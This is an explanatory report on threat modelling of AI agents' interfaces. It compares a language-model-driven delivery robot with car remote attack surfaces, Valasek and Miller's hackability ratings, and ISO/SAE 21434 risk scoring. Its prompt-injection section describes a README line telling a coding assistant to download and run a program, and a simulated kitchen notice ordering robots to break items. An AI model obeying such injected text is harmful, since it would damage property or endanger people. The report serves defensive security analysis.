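# Threat modelling of AI systems' interfaces to tools, sensors and actuators

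## What does it mean to model the threats at an AI system's interfaces?

Threat modelling is a software security practice in which a system's designers work out, ideally before they build it, what an attacker could do to it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the designers want to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. AI systems take in text, files, images and sound, and many now also act by running programs, sending messages or driving motors. Every point where data enters or an action leaves is an interface. A single system can have dozens, so much of the work is deciding which are the most dangerous. Car security engineers faced this problem some years earlier, and their methods are the usual starting point for ranking interfaces that lead to physical action.

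### A delivery robot, from instruction to wheel

The example in this section is a sidewalk delivery robot with a language model in charge of the driving. Its body is like those of existing commercial robots. Serve Robotics (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,000 in the United States, and Coco Robotics has a model that travels at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes and has up to six compartments that open to different customers (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). Neither source describes a language model in that role. The example's software follows the design that Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analysed for a ground robot in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, with sensors and motors on the vehicle, a server that coordinates the work, and a language model that an outside company hosts in the cloud. The combination is plausible because *Butter-Bench*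 (2025) already tests a language model running a robot on a household errand, in which it must find the packages by the door, work out which one probably holds butter, and deliver it.

Suppose a restaurant's dispatcher types an instruction for a robot to take the order in compartment two to the side entrance of number 14 and open the compartment for the customer. A user interface on the server receives the text and checks the sender's login and the form of the message, but it cannot check whether the request is sensible. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, passes the text to a prompt builder, which assembles one long document for the language model. The document contains the dispatcher's words, notes on the task so far, the operator's safety rules, and a vision model's description of the scene, based on data from the robot's sensors. (A sensor is a device that turns something physical,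 such as light or distance, into data.) The server sends the document to the language model, which returns a plan.

The plan contains tool calls, which are structured requests from a model for other software to do something, in this case to drive to a position on the map or to release lock two. The orchestrator looks up each request in a library of available skills, turns it into a command and sends it by radio to the robot, where a controller drives the wheel motors. Motors and locks are actuators, devices that turn a command into physical change. After the robot moves, the cameras deliver a new scene and the cycle starts again.

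Two parts of this chain, the vision model and the language model, are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Commercial fleets are also moving towards learned components. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a machine-translated Reuters report, describes a model that Serve introduced after relying on hand-coded navigation. The model was built on the fleet's delivery data and uses cameras and laser ranging to infer what nearby people intend to do. The example robot as a whole is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools or machinery.

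### Where an attacker could get in

The robot's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data into it. To find them, Nagaraja and colleagues drew the design as a diagram of data flows and marked the trust boundaries, the lines across which data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They put one boundary around the server and another around the robot. Everything else stayed outside, including the user, the street and the cloud model itself. Data crosses the boundaries in six places, which on the delivery robot look like this:

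| Crossing | What passes | One attack from the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Instructions in, status reports out | An outsider with a stolen login submits a harmful task |
| Server and cloud model | Prompt out, plan back | Someone on the network substitutes another plan |
| Fixed street camera to server | Video | A rogue video source takes the camera's place |
| Outside services, such as maps | Queries out, data back | A compromised service returns text that contains instructions |
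| Server and robot | Commands out, sensor data back | Someone replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and street | Movement out, sensor readings in | Someone puts up a deceptive sign |

Real delivery robots have more interfaces than this. Serve's robots call for a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the ground when they are stuck or under attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). Coco's customers unlock the lid from their phones, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. Such an unlock request need not pass through a language model, and an analyst who looked only at the model would miss it.

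Besides listing crossings, a threat model states what to protect and which threats to consider. Nagaraja and colleagues included safe physical behaviour among their primary objectives. They considered threats from people with network access, corrupt outside services, anyone who can tamper with what the cameras see, malicious or unwitting users, and someone with sustained physical access to the hardware. They excluded poisoned training data, attackers who already hold privileged access, and attacks that need the resources of a state. They treated the cloud model as an untrusted adviser throughout. Another analyst could choose different limits and produce a different threat model for the same machine.

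An attack path is the chain of steps from an attacker's first input at an entry point to a harm such as a collision. The shortest one in the analysis begins with a malicious instruction at the user interface and ends with the robot driving into an obstacle or a restricted area. This attack succeeds only if the text enters the system, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and every later check misses the plan. In the design under study, no later check tests whether a plan is safe, because the orchestrator checks only its syntax. Safety therefore depends entirely on the model's training to refuse, which the attacker's text is meant to defeat. The analysis is based on a diagram and has not yet been tested on a physical robot, though it cites RoboPAIR, an automated attack that other researchers used to induce harmful actions in a robot.

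### The comparison with cars

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), some of which receive signals from outside while others move heavy parts. *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) puts their number at 20 to 100 per car, each responsible for one or more features such as seatbelt tightening or anti-lock braking. The units share data, and by the 1980s the separate wires between them had become unwieldy. Bosch released the Controller Area Network (CAN) in 1986, according to *SoK*, a research review by Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025). The CAN bus is a pair of wires that many units share to exchange short, fixed-format messages. No unit is in charge of the others. Each puts its messages on the wires, and any unit on the same bus can read them.

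Bosch designed the CAN bus for cars with no outside connections. Carmakers later added Bluetooth, cellular modems and media players, often on the same internal network. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues pointed out in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that each component on a bus has at least implicit access to every other. Control of a CD player alone gives an attacker little, but manufacturers had connected the player to the CAN bus for purposes such as playing chimes and updating firmware. The researchers showed that a doctored song file could therefore give an attacker a route to the rest of the car.

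The delivery robot is built in much the same way, with many small inputs, shared internal channels and a few parts that move things. Its most important shared channel is the prompt, where the dispatcher's words, a map service's reply and the text of a shop sign appear next to each other. The comparison is limited because a CAN message has a fixed layout, while a prompt can contain anything.

### Prompt injection and sensor spoofing

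A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream. Developers can label the parts of the stream and train the model to respect the labels, but nothing enforces the labels the way an operating system enforces file permissions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes such separation as helpful but not yet reliable. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text or other content that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction.

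An injection is direct when the attacker writes into the channel that sets the model's task, and indirect when the attacker's text arrives in material the model reads on someone else's behalf. In an example from the survey, a user makes an ordinary request for a coding assistant to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file telling the AI to download and run a program. If the assistant copies the file into its prompt and has access to a command line, it may well do so.

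A robot can also receive an indirect injection through an object in the scene, such as a printed sign. This is called physical prompt injection. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested direct injection and simulated notices in a virtual kitchen where one language model directed several robots. For the direct attack, they added text to the task description. For the indirect attack, they left the task description unchanged and added text to the robots' observations, as though a camera had read a notice on the counter. One such notice labelled a mug and an egg as contaminated and included an order to break them.

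The injected text produced the attacker's actions. Text aimed at one robot also affected its teammates because they all shared a single prompt, which played the same role as the bus in the CD player example. Calling the model separately for each robot lowered the attacker's success rate but didn't reduce it to zero. These results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often a real sign would work. No camera had to read the text, so the success rates are an upper bound in that respect. The model was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer systems had long overtaken by 2026.

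Sensor spoofing differs from a malicious sign because it makes the measurement itself false. A fake GPS signal can make a robot miscalculate its position, light fired at a laser rangefinder can make it register an obstacle that isn't there, and sound at the right frequency can make a motion sensor report a rotation that never happened. A malicious sign is really there, and the camera captures it correctly. The failure comes afterwards, when the system treats the words on the sign as an instruction.

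Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, base their classification of attacks on this difference. They write an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker compromises, M the method, P the path through later components and E the final effect. (They call B₀ alone the "attack surface", a narrower sense than usual.) A sign and a phantom obstacle can have the same E, such as a robot halting in the middle of a crossing, but they need different defences because they differ in B₀. A more robust rangefinder would not protect against the sign, nor would a rule that scene text may never change the task protect against the phantom.

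Some attacks fit the distinction badly. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model misidentify what it sees. The camera records the patch accurately, yet Liu and colleagues group it with corrupted sensor signals. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, covers an attack in which someone on the network between robot and model rewrites the sensor data in transit. The survey counts this as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker changes nothing in the robot's surroundings. It also describes a threat model that treats any channel feeding the model as a possible route of attack, which is probably a safer starting point than any set of categories.

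### Why analysts rank, and by what

Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram of a single ground robot has 26 data flows, and several kinds of attack apply to most of them. No team can secure everything equally well, so it has to set priorities. Valasek and Miller had the same difficulty with cars. They would have had to examine each component closely to learn whether it had an exploitable flaw, which would have taken "a massive effort" for a large number of vehicles. Instead, they compared features they could determine from technical documentation, and conceded that a car that looks exposed might be quite secure.

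That work yields three criteria. Reachability is who can deliver input to a component, from how far away and with what access. Input complexity is the variety of input a component must interpret; more varied input gives an attacker more options. Physical authority is the physical actions a component can cause, directly or through other components.

On the delivery robot, an analyst with limited time would start with the street-facing camera rather than the customer's unlock code. Anyone on the pavement can put any text or picture in front of the camera, and the robot steers partly by what the camera captures. The unlock code is a short string held by one customer, and it opens one lid.

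The ranking assumes an attacker, but harm can occur without one. A language model can return a plan that is well formed but dangerous, such as one that calls for full speed in a confined space. One subtask in *Butter-Bench* is to wait until the user has confirmed the pick-up, and a robot can fail it without any attacker by driving off too early. Liu and colleagues distinguish such cases by cause, so that missing an obstacle through ordinary misperception is a safety failure and missing it because of an adversarial patch is a security failure, even though the collision may be identical. Physical authority matters even when nobody wants to do harm, whereas reachability by an attacker does not, so it is worth limiting what the model can make the wheels and locks do even on a robot that nobody ever attacks.

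## How did researchers rank the remote attack surfaces of cars?

Early demonstrations of car hacking required physical access to the car. Checkoway and colleagues accepted that critics could fairly call this threat model unrealistic, and in 2011 they investigated whether an attacker could compromise a car remotely. They got in through the CD player, using a doctored song file, and through mechanics' tools, Bluetooth and the cellular radio. The Bluetooth and cellular attacks let them run their own code on the telematics unit, the computer that connects a car to the phone network, and the cellular attack needed no action from the driver. The same group found a way to take over the unit that linked a less important CAN bus to the one with the brakes. According to the research group's own CAESS *FAQ*, the team had prepared an earlier version of the paper for a National Academy of Sciences committee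 on unintended acceleration.

These results came from one model of car and gave little information about others. Valasek and Miller wanted to compare many models, so in 2014 they described 21 cars from model years 2006 to 2015 and rated 20 of them.

### The three stages of a remote attack

Valasek and Miller divided a remote attack with physical consequences into three stages. First, the attacker sends a wireless signal that exploits a flaw in a unit that receives outside signals, and so gets code running on that unit. This is enough for some attacks, such as listening to conversations in the car if the compromised unit is a telematics unit that controls a microphone. But a unit that processes radio signals usually can't brake or steer.

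The attacker therefore has to send messages across the internal network to a unit that can. This is trivial in some cars. In others, a gateway (a unit that passes messages between two networks) separates the two units, so the attacker must either trick it into forwarding the messages or take it over too.

In the last stage, the attacker tries to make the target unit do something unsafe. The attacker has to work out the exact format of the right messages, which differs between manufacturers and perhaps between models and years. The target may also have its own protections. Some units ignore certain messages while the car is moving, and a steering unit may accept parking commands only at very low speed or allow the lane-keeping system to make only small movements of the wheel.

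Valasek and Miller chose a visible property to stand in for each stage:

- For the initial compromise they looked at the attack surface, by which they meant the car's wireless interfaces.
- For the crossing they looked at network architecture, and in particular at whether units that listen to the outside share a bus with units that control the car's movement.
- For the unsafe action they listed cyber-physical features, in which a computer moves the car in response to network messages. Adaptive cruise control, automatic braking, parking assistance and lane keeping are the main ones.

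They counted features because attacks are easier when the manufacturer has already built in the dangerous action. In their earlier work on a Toyota Prius, the collision-prevention system stopped the car whenever certain CAN messages arrived, so they could trigger it without a flaw in the brake software. In this report's terms, their attack surface combines reachability with input complexity, while architecture and features together determine physical authority.

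### Seven wireless interfaces

Most of the reasoning about reachability and complexity is in the survey's review of individual interfaces, which uses a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Prius as its main examples.

| Interface | Range | What the receiving unit has to interpret | Valasek and Miller's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-theft chip in the key | About 10 cm | One identification code | Very small surface, mainly of interest to thieves |
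| Tyre-pressure sensor | About 1 m | Pressure readings | Rather small, but with signs of unsafe code |
| Key fob | 5 to 20 m | Encrypted identification data | Quite small |
| Bluetooth | About 10 m, possibly more | Contacts, calls, music and pictures | One of the biggest and most viable surfaces |
| Radio data | About 100 m in practice | Station names and song titles | A possible route, less likely than Bluetooth |
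| Cellular | Anywhere with coverage | Voice and data | The "holy grail" for attackers |
| Apps and web browsers | None given | Web pages, apps, internet services | Many new routes, by methods attackers already know |

The anti-theft chip is the easiest attack surface to dismiss. When the driver turns the key, the car sends out a radio signal, the chip replies with its code, and the engine keeps running only if the code is right. The car's software interprets only this code, so Valasek and Miller found it hard to imagine an exploitable flaw there. An attacker who found one would still have to be within a hand's width of the steering column.

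The other judgements reflect the complexity of the receiving software as well as range. A key fob can work at twice the distance of Bluetooth, but its receiver needs only enough code to decrypt a short signal, recognise the key and register replacements. Radio data, the text that accompanies a broadcast, travels about ten times as far as Bluetooth, yet the researchers still considered it the lesser threat. A Bluetooth connection carries many kinds of data, and the software that handles it, the Bluetooth stack, is large and has had flaws in the past. Codenomicon, a security testing company, had already found many crashes in common car receivers.

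A phone that has never paired with the car can still send data to part of its Bluetooth stack. Valasek and Miller rated attacks by this route as the most dangerous Bluetooth attacks because anyone in range can attempt them. An attack that works only after pairing needs some cooperation from the driver. On the Escape, someone has to press a button in the car and then type a six-digit number from its display into the phone.

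Cellular is at the top mostly because of its range, since the attacker can be anywhere the car has a signal. Browsers and apps are also at the top because they are complex and attackers had practised on desktop computers for years. "Once you add a Web browser to a car, it's over," Miller said when he and Valasek presented the survey at the Black Hat security conference, according to eWeek's *Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2014). Valasek and Miller scanned the 2014 Jeep Cherokee's Wi-Fi hotspot and found two open network ports.

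Simple input is only weak evidence of safety, as the tyre-pressure sensor illustrates. Other researchers had crashed the receiving unit by radio and in some cases permanently disabled it. Valasek and Miller took this as a sign that the unit's software handled data unsafely and that an attacker might also be able to run code on it. In many cars the unit only switches on a warning light. But across the survey, the receivers for tyre pressure and key fobs, which look least worrying by range and complexity, were the remotely reachable units most likely to share a network with units that control the car's movement.

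Valasek and Miller gave no rule for weighing range against complexity. Their ranking is plausible, but another analyst could reach a different one from the same facts.

### From network diagrams to ratings

The 2014 Jeep Cherokee did badly on all three properties. Its radio handled Bluetooth, cellular and internet connections, and Chrysler had connected it to both of the car's CAN buses. One bus served components such as the doors, seats and air conditioning, and the other served the brakes, power steering, adaptive cruise control and parking assistance. An attacker who took over the radio could therefore send messages to the brakes without crossing a gateway.

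The 2014 Audi A8 had a similar set of wireless interfaces, but its Bluetooth and cellular units were on a separate multimedia network, with a gateway between that network and the brakes. Auto123, a car magazine, reported that the A8 won praise for this gateway. The 2014 Dodge Viper also kept its phone and internet functions off the bus with the brakes, and it had no cyber-physical features at all. (Under that heading the survey has the single word "Fast".)

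Valasek and Miller rated each property from two minuses to two pluses, where more pluses mean an easier target. They published no key to the signs. The table shows 10 of the 20 cars. Its last column, which is not from the survey, adds up the ratings, counting each plus as 1 and each minus as −1.

| Car | Attack surface | Network architecture | Cyber-physical features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
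| 2014 Jeep Cherokee | ++ | ++ | ++ | 6 |
| 2015 Cadillac Escalade | ++ | + | + | 4 |
| 2014 Infiniti Q50 | ++ | + | + | 4 |
| 2014 Toyota Prius | + | + | ++ | 4 |
| 2014 Dodge Ram 3500 | ++ | ++ | −− | 2 |
| 2014 Audi A8 | ++ | −− | + | 1 |
| 2014 BMW 3 Series | ++ | −− | + | 1 |
| 2014 Honda Accord | − | + | + | 1 |
| 2014 Dodge Viper | ++ | − | −− | −1 |
| 2006 Ford Fusion | −− | −− | −− | −6 |

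They ranked the Cherokee, the Escalade and the Q50 as the most "hackable" cars, in that order, and the Viper, the A8 and the Accord as the least. Miller told Dark Reading that the worst cars had the most features, all on one network, while the best had fewer features on separate networks, and *Meet the World's Most Hackable Car* repeats this explanation. It fits the Cherokee and the Viper, but only partly fits the A8, which had plenty of features and must owe its place to the separation.

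The sum agrees with the survey about the Cherokee, which is the only car with a 6. The Escalade, the Q50 and the 2010 and 2014 Prius models all have a 4, so the sum doesn't determine which two of them belong in the top three. Press reports at the time also differed. Dark Reading's *The World's Most Hackable Cars* (2014) named the same three cars as the survey, but a CNNMoney report had the 2014 Prius in place of the Q50, according to *Most 'hackable' vehicles are Jeep, Escalade, Infiniti and Prius* (l33tdawg, 2014).

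Multiplying the ratings may be better than adding them, because an attack fails if any one stage fails. Multiplying wouldn't break this tie, though, because each of the tied cars has one double plus and two single pluses, and any formula that treats the columns alike must give them the same score. Giving attack surface extra weight would move both Prius models down but leave the Escalade and the Q50 tied, since their ratings are identical.

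The list of least hackable cars is harder to reproduce. The four lowest sums among all 20 cars belong to older cars, and none of those four is on the list. The 2006 Fusion has the lowest sum. Valasek and Miller presumably ranked only the newest models, though they did not say so. Auto123 named the 2006 Fusion, the 2006 Prius and the 2010 Range Rover Sport as the most secure, which roughly matches the sums when older cars are included.

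Among the newest models, the Viper has the lowest sum, and the A8, the Accord and two BMWs tie for second lowest at 1. The A8 and both BMWs have identical ratings, so any formula that puts the A8 below the Accord also puts the BMWs below it, and the Accord drops out of the bottom three. No formula can produce the published order from the ratings unless someone breaks a tie by hand. The lists must therefore include some judgement that the ratings don't record.

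The survey also found, without relying on the signs, that in 6 of the 14 newest cars (13 from model year 2014, plus the 2015 Escalade), at least one unit with a remote interface was not separated from a unit with physical control. The number of units was growing quickly, from 23 in the 2006 Prius to 40 in the 2014 model, and from 11 to 34 in comparable Infinitis. Manufacturers found it easier to connect a new feature to an existing network than to run new wires.

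### What the survey could not measure

Valasek and Miller worked from manufacturers' technical information sites and did not test each car. Finding a single network diagram could take hours, and they left out some manufacturers because the websites were too difficult to use. The resulting data is uneven. For example, the entry for the Escalade, which ranked second, includes a powertrain network with the same six units, under the same BMW abbreviations, as the entry for the BMW 3 Series. This is probably a copying mistake, but it may not have affected the Escalade's rating, because the entry also shows the telematics unit on the same high-speed network as the brakes.

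A diagram also doesn't show how well a separation works. Valasek and Miller had rarely seen a manufacturer divide a network for security; the usual reason was that the buses could not communicate directly. A car with a good architecture rating might therefore have a gateway that is easy to get past. They said they could not tell how much the separate networks would hinder an attacker.

A more basic limitation is that attack surface is a proxy for flaws that nobody has found yet. Valasek and Miller pointed out that the best-looking car might be trivial to exploit and an exposed-looking one might be secure. A manufacturer could reasonably treat the ranking as a reason to investigate. Chrysler's spokesman said the company would try to verify the claims and fix any problem that warranted it, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Pros Say Some Cars More ‘Hackable’ Than Others* (2014). Miller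 and Valasek went on to attack the Cherokee remotely in 2015.

The survey excluded attacks that end at the first unit, such as eavesdropping through the telematics system, and attacks that deceive a sensor. Valasek and Miller called the second kind interesting and gave the example of someone sending radar signals that make a car's collision-detection system falsely detect an imminent crash, so that the car brakes.

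This omission matters more for learned components than any problem with the ratings does. An attacker who deceives a sensor doesn't need to run code on any unit or send a message across a gateway, because the car's own systems carry the false reading to the brakes in correctly formatted messages from the correct sender. The Cherokee had a forward-facing camera on the same bus as its brakes and steering, but the survey's table of entry points for that car lists only radio interfaces and internet services. The survey describes lane keeping, which relies on a camera, as something an attacker could abuse by sending messages, but never as an entry point. An analyst who applied the method unchanged to the delivery robot would list its radio links and miss the street-facing camera.

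### An attempt to compute the attack surface

In *Attack Surface and Vulnerability Assessment of Automotive Electronic Control Units*, published a year after the survey, Salfer and Eckert of the Technical University of Munich described the 2014 ratings as subjective. They proposed replacing expert opinion with a metric that a program could compute from a control unit's development data and its flash image, the file of software that the manufacturer loads onto it.

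The method starts with a list of attack surface spots, places where something from outside could influence what the software does. Most are forms of incoming data, such as the input fields of diagnostic functions, files from the user and routine signals like the car's speed. Apps, the routine for replacing the unit's software and hardware features such as debugging ports also count. The next step is to estimate the probability that at least one spot contains a vulnerability:

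P = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Here n is the number of lines of code behind all the spots, and v is the number of vulnerabilities per line. Because v is hard to measure, Salfer and Eckert derived it from the rate of ordinary defects. They assumed that mature software has one defect per thousand lines and that 3 percent of defects affect security, based on earlier statistical work that had found 1 to 5 percent. This makes v equal to 0.00003. In their example, a control unit has 200 spots with an average of five lines each, so n is 1,000 and P is about 3 percent.

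The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In the same example, P is about 1 percent at the low end of the 1 to 5 percent range and about 5 percent at the high end. The amount of code matters even more. If 100,000 lines handled incoming data, the formula would give about 95 percent. This difference illustrates the survey's contrast between an anti-theft chip and a Bluetooth stack. However, the formula treats every line as equally likely to contain a flaw, and real code is less uniform.

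The metric then estimates the cost of an attack. An attacker tests one spot after another and stops at the first vulnerability. If there are k spots and each is vulnerable with probability p, the expected number of tests is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p. For the example unit, this is about 197 of the 200 spots, because an attacker will usually test everything and find nothing. (The paper mistakenly uses v, the density per line, in place of p, but this makes little difference here, giving 199.) The expected cost of finding a vulnerability is the expected number of tests times the average cost of one, plus the cost of setting up.

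Exploiting the flaw adds three further costs:

- **Access.** Diagnostic functions may require a key, for example. Salfer and Eckert cite an earlier finding that some units used a 16-bit key and made the attacker wait ten seconds between attempts, which meant that an attacker could find the key by trial and error within 15 days. Switching the unit off and on shortened this to a day and a half.
- **Basic exploitation.** This depends on the kind of input. Text strings and other variable-length data are fairly easy to exploit in a language such as C, which does not check automatically whether the data fits the space set aside for it. A single number is much harder to exploit.
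- **Countermeasures.** Manufacturers can make it harder to run injected code, for instance by marking parts of memory as non-executable or by randomising memory addresses.

Salfer and Eckert expressed all of these as amounts of money for a defined reference attacker, so that an analyst could compare them with labour costs or black-market prices for vulnerabilities. Their method treats input complexity more precisely than the survey did, because both the amount of code and the type of data affect the score.

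There is little evidence that the numbers are right. Salfer and Eckert checked the metric by consulting experts, which they admitted was rather subjective. They suggested using data from penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but warned that such data would soon be out of date. They also applied the metric to a modern car's network, but simplified, altered and anonymised the resulting attack graph, a diagram of likely routes from one unit to the next, before publishing it. hack.lu's *Automotive Security Analyzer for Exploitability Risks* (2025) describes Salfer's later tool, which searches whole cars' networks for likely attack paths. Salfer (2025), in *Automotive Security Analyzer for Exploitability Risks (AutoSAlfER)*, still refers to the 2015 paper for how to calculate each unit's exploitability.

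On its own, the 2015 metric covers only the initial compromise, since it leaves out the network around a unit and the unit's value to an attacker. It also considers only the injection of malicious code, not the misuse of valid communication. A harmful instruction typed into the delivery robot's user interface and a deceptive sign correctly recorded by its camera are both valid communication. Neither needs a programming error to succeed, so a robot with flawless code and a score of zero on this metric could still be vulnerable to both attacks.

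## How does the car industry's standard rate an attack?

Valasek and Miller were outsiders to the industry when they ranked cars, and manufacturers did not have to produce rankings of their own. In 2021, UN Regulation No. 155 made a cybersecurity risk assessment a condition for approving a new type of vehicle in the countries that apply it. ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published the same year by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering society SAE, describes how to carry out such an assessment. Its procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5.

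### The regulation and the standard

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two tiers of approval. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to handle risk over a vehicle's life, and then a separate approval for each vehicle type. The current version of the rules, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The certificate lasts at most three years. Authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's elements, their interactions and any external systems. An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider.

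The regulation does not prescribe a rating method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about risk assessment. The standard sets out what to do but not how, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) observe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. The numbers and tables below are examples from the standard's annexes, and a company may replace them with its own.

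Both documents are under revision. In September 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft supplement that clarifies the regulation's scope, and the vote on it is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The standard is still in its first edition. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the responsible working group, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and last at least three years. The group had decided to keep the scope and structure and add guidance, including at least two examples.

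A companion specification, PAS 8475, is closer to publication. It covers assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly engineers develop and test a component. It also covers targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have once protections are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it to be published in early 2026, but DIN, the German standards body, still listed a draft dated July in *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026).

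### From asset to risk value

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) adapts the standard's worked example about headlamps for a study of Bluetooth attacks. An analyst first defines the item, which is the component or group of components under assessment. In this example, the item is the headlamp system. A body control unit sends a lamp request over a CAN bus to the power switch that turns the lamps on and off, and a camera unit reports approaching cars so that the lamps can dip. A gateway links this bus to the diagnostic port and to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth and cellular interfaces. These interfaces are outside the item, but an attacker could use them to reach it.

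The choice of item affects which attacks the analyst finds. Yang and colleagues write that an analyst assessing a whole vehicle assumes attackers cannot directly reach its internal parts, whereas an analyst assessing one function can include a debugging connector on a chip.

The analyst then lists the assets (the things of value in the item) and the property of each that needs protection: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The lamp request is an asset because its integrity matters. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if that property is lost. In the example, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a tree.

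A threat scenario gives the cause of the damage, in this case someone spoofing the lamp request. An attack path gives the steps, such as taking over the navigation unit by Bluetooth and using it to send false lamp requests through the gateway. Analysts can find attack paths by working backwards from the threat, usually with a branching diagram called an attack tree, or forwards from known weaknesses.

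The damage scenario gets an impact rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Operational impact is the loss of vehicle functions. The safety scale comes from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for preventing accidents caused by faults. A collision with a tree can kill, so a safety rating of severe is reasonable. The attacker's technique does not affect the impact rating. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) points out that a sophisticated laboratory attack on a low-value asset is still a low-impact scenario.

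Each attack path gets a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example is to use the highest rating among them. The analyst then looks up the risk value in a matrix. This is the standard's example, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces it:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
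|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A threat scenario that leads to several damage scenarios has a separate risk value for each. For every risk, the manufacturer must decide whether to avoid it by removing the source, reduce it, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. In the headlamp example, the manufacturer could remove Bluetooth from the navigation unit or make the gateway block lamp requests from the navigation unit's side. If the manufacturer retains a risk because of an assumption, it records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor later.

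### Three ways to rate feasibility

The simplest of the standard's three example approaches rates an attack only by its vector, meaning how far away, logically or physically, the attacker can be. An attack over a network such as the internet rates high, one from an adjacent position such as Bluetooth range rates medium, one that needs local access to the system rates low, and one that needs physical contact rates very low.

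Another approach comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for scoring software flaws. It uses only the exploitability part of the score:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

A higher E means an easier attack. V is the weight for the attack vector. C is the weight for attack complexity, which is 0.77 if complexity is low and 0.44 if it is high. P is the weight for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, which is 0.85 for none, 0.62 for low and 0.27 for high. U is 0.85 if the attack works without any action by a user and 0.62 if it needs one. The next table compares the two approaches. Its last column shows the largest possible E for each vector, with C, P and U at their highest values.

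| Attack vector | Rating by vector alone | CVSS weight V | Largest possible E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 0.85 | 3.89 |
| Adjacent | Medium | 0.62 | 2.84 |
| Local | Low | 0.55 | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 0.20 | 0.91 |

(Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the top weight for V. This is probably a slip, because a maximum of 3.89 requires 0.85.)

Thresholds convert E into one of the four ratings. Breier and Hou give 1.05 as the upper limit for a "very low" rating. The smallest possible E is 0.12, so this limit is about a quarter of the way up the range. If the four ratings divide the range equally, the other two boundaries are about 2.0 and 2.95. The CVSS ratings below assume those values.

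The attack-potential approach estimates the attacker's effort. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst gives the path points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
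| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item refers to how secret the necessary information is, and window of opportunity refers to how easily and for how long the attacker can get access.

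Car security engineers used attack potential before the standard existed. The EVITA project combined it with attack trees and considered whether the driver could still avoid an accident. HEAVENS is another earlier method, and its version 2.0 added damage scenarios and attack paths to match the standard.

### A Bluetooth flaw rated three ways

Suppose the Bluetooth stack in the navigation unit has a flaw that lets an attacker within range run code without pairing a phone. The attacker uses the flaw to switch off the headlamps, and the impact is severe.

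If the attack is rated only by its vector, Bluetooth counts as adjacent, so feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. Those ratings would be the same if the attack needed a paired phone.

The attacker needs no privileges and no help from the driver. With low attack complexity, the CVSS formula gives E = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84, which is medium. If the driver had to pair a phone, E would fall to 2.07, only just medium. If no pairing were needed but complexity were high, for instance because the attack worked only under conditions outside the attacker's control, E would be 1.62, which is low.

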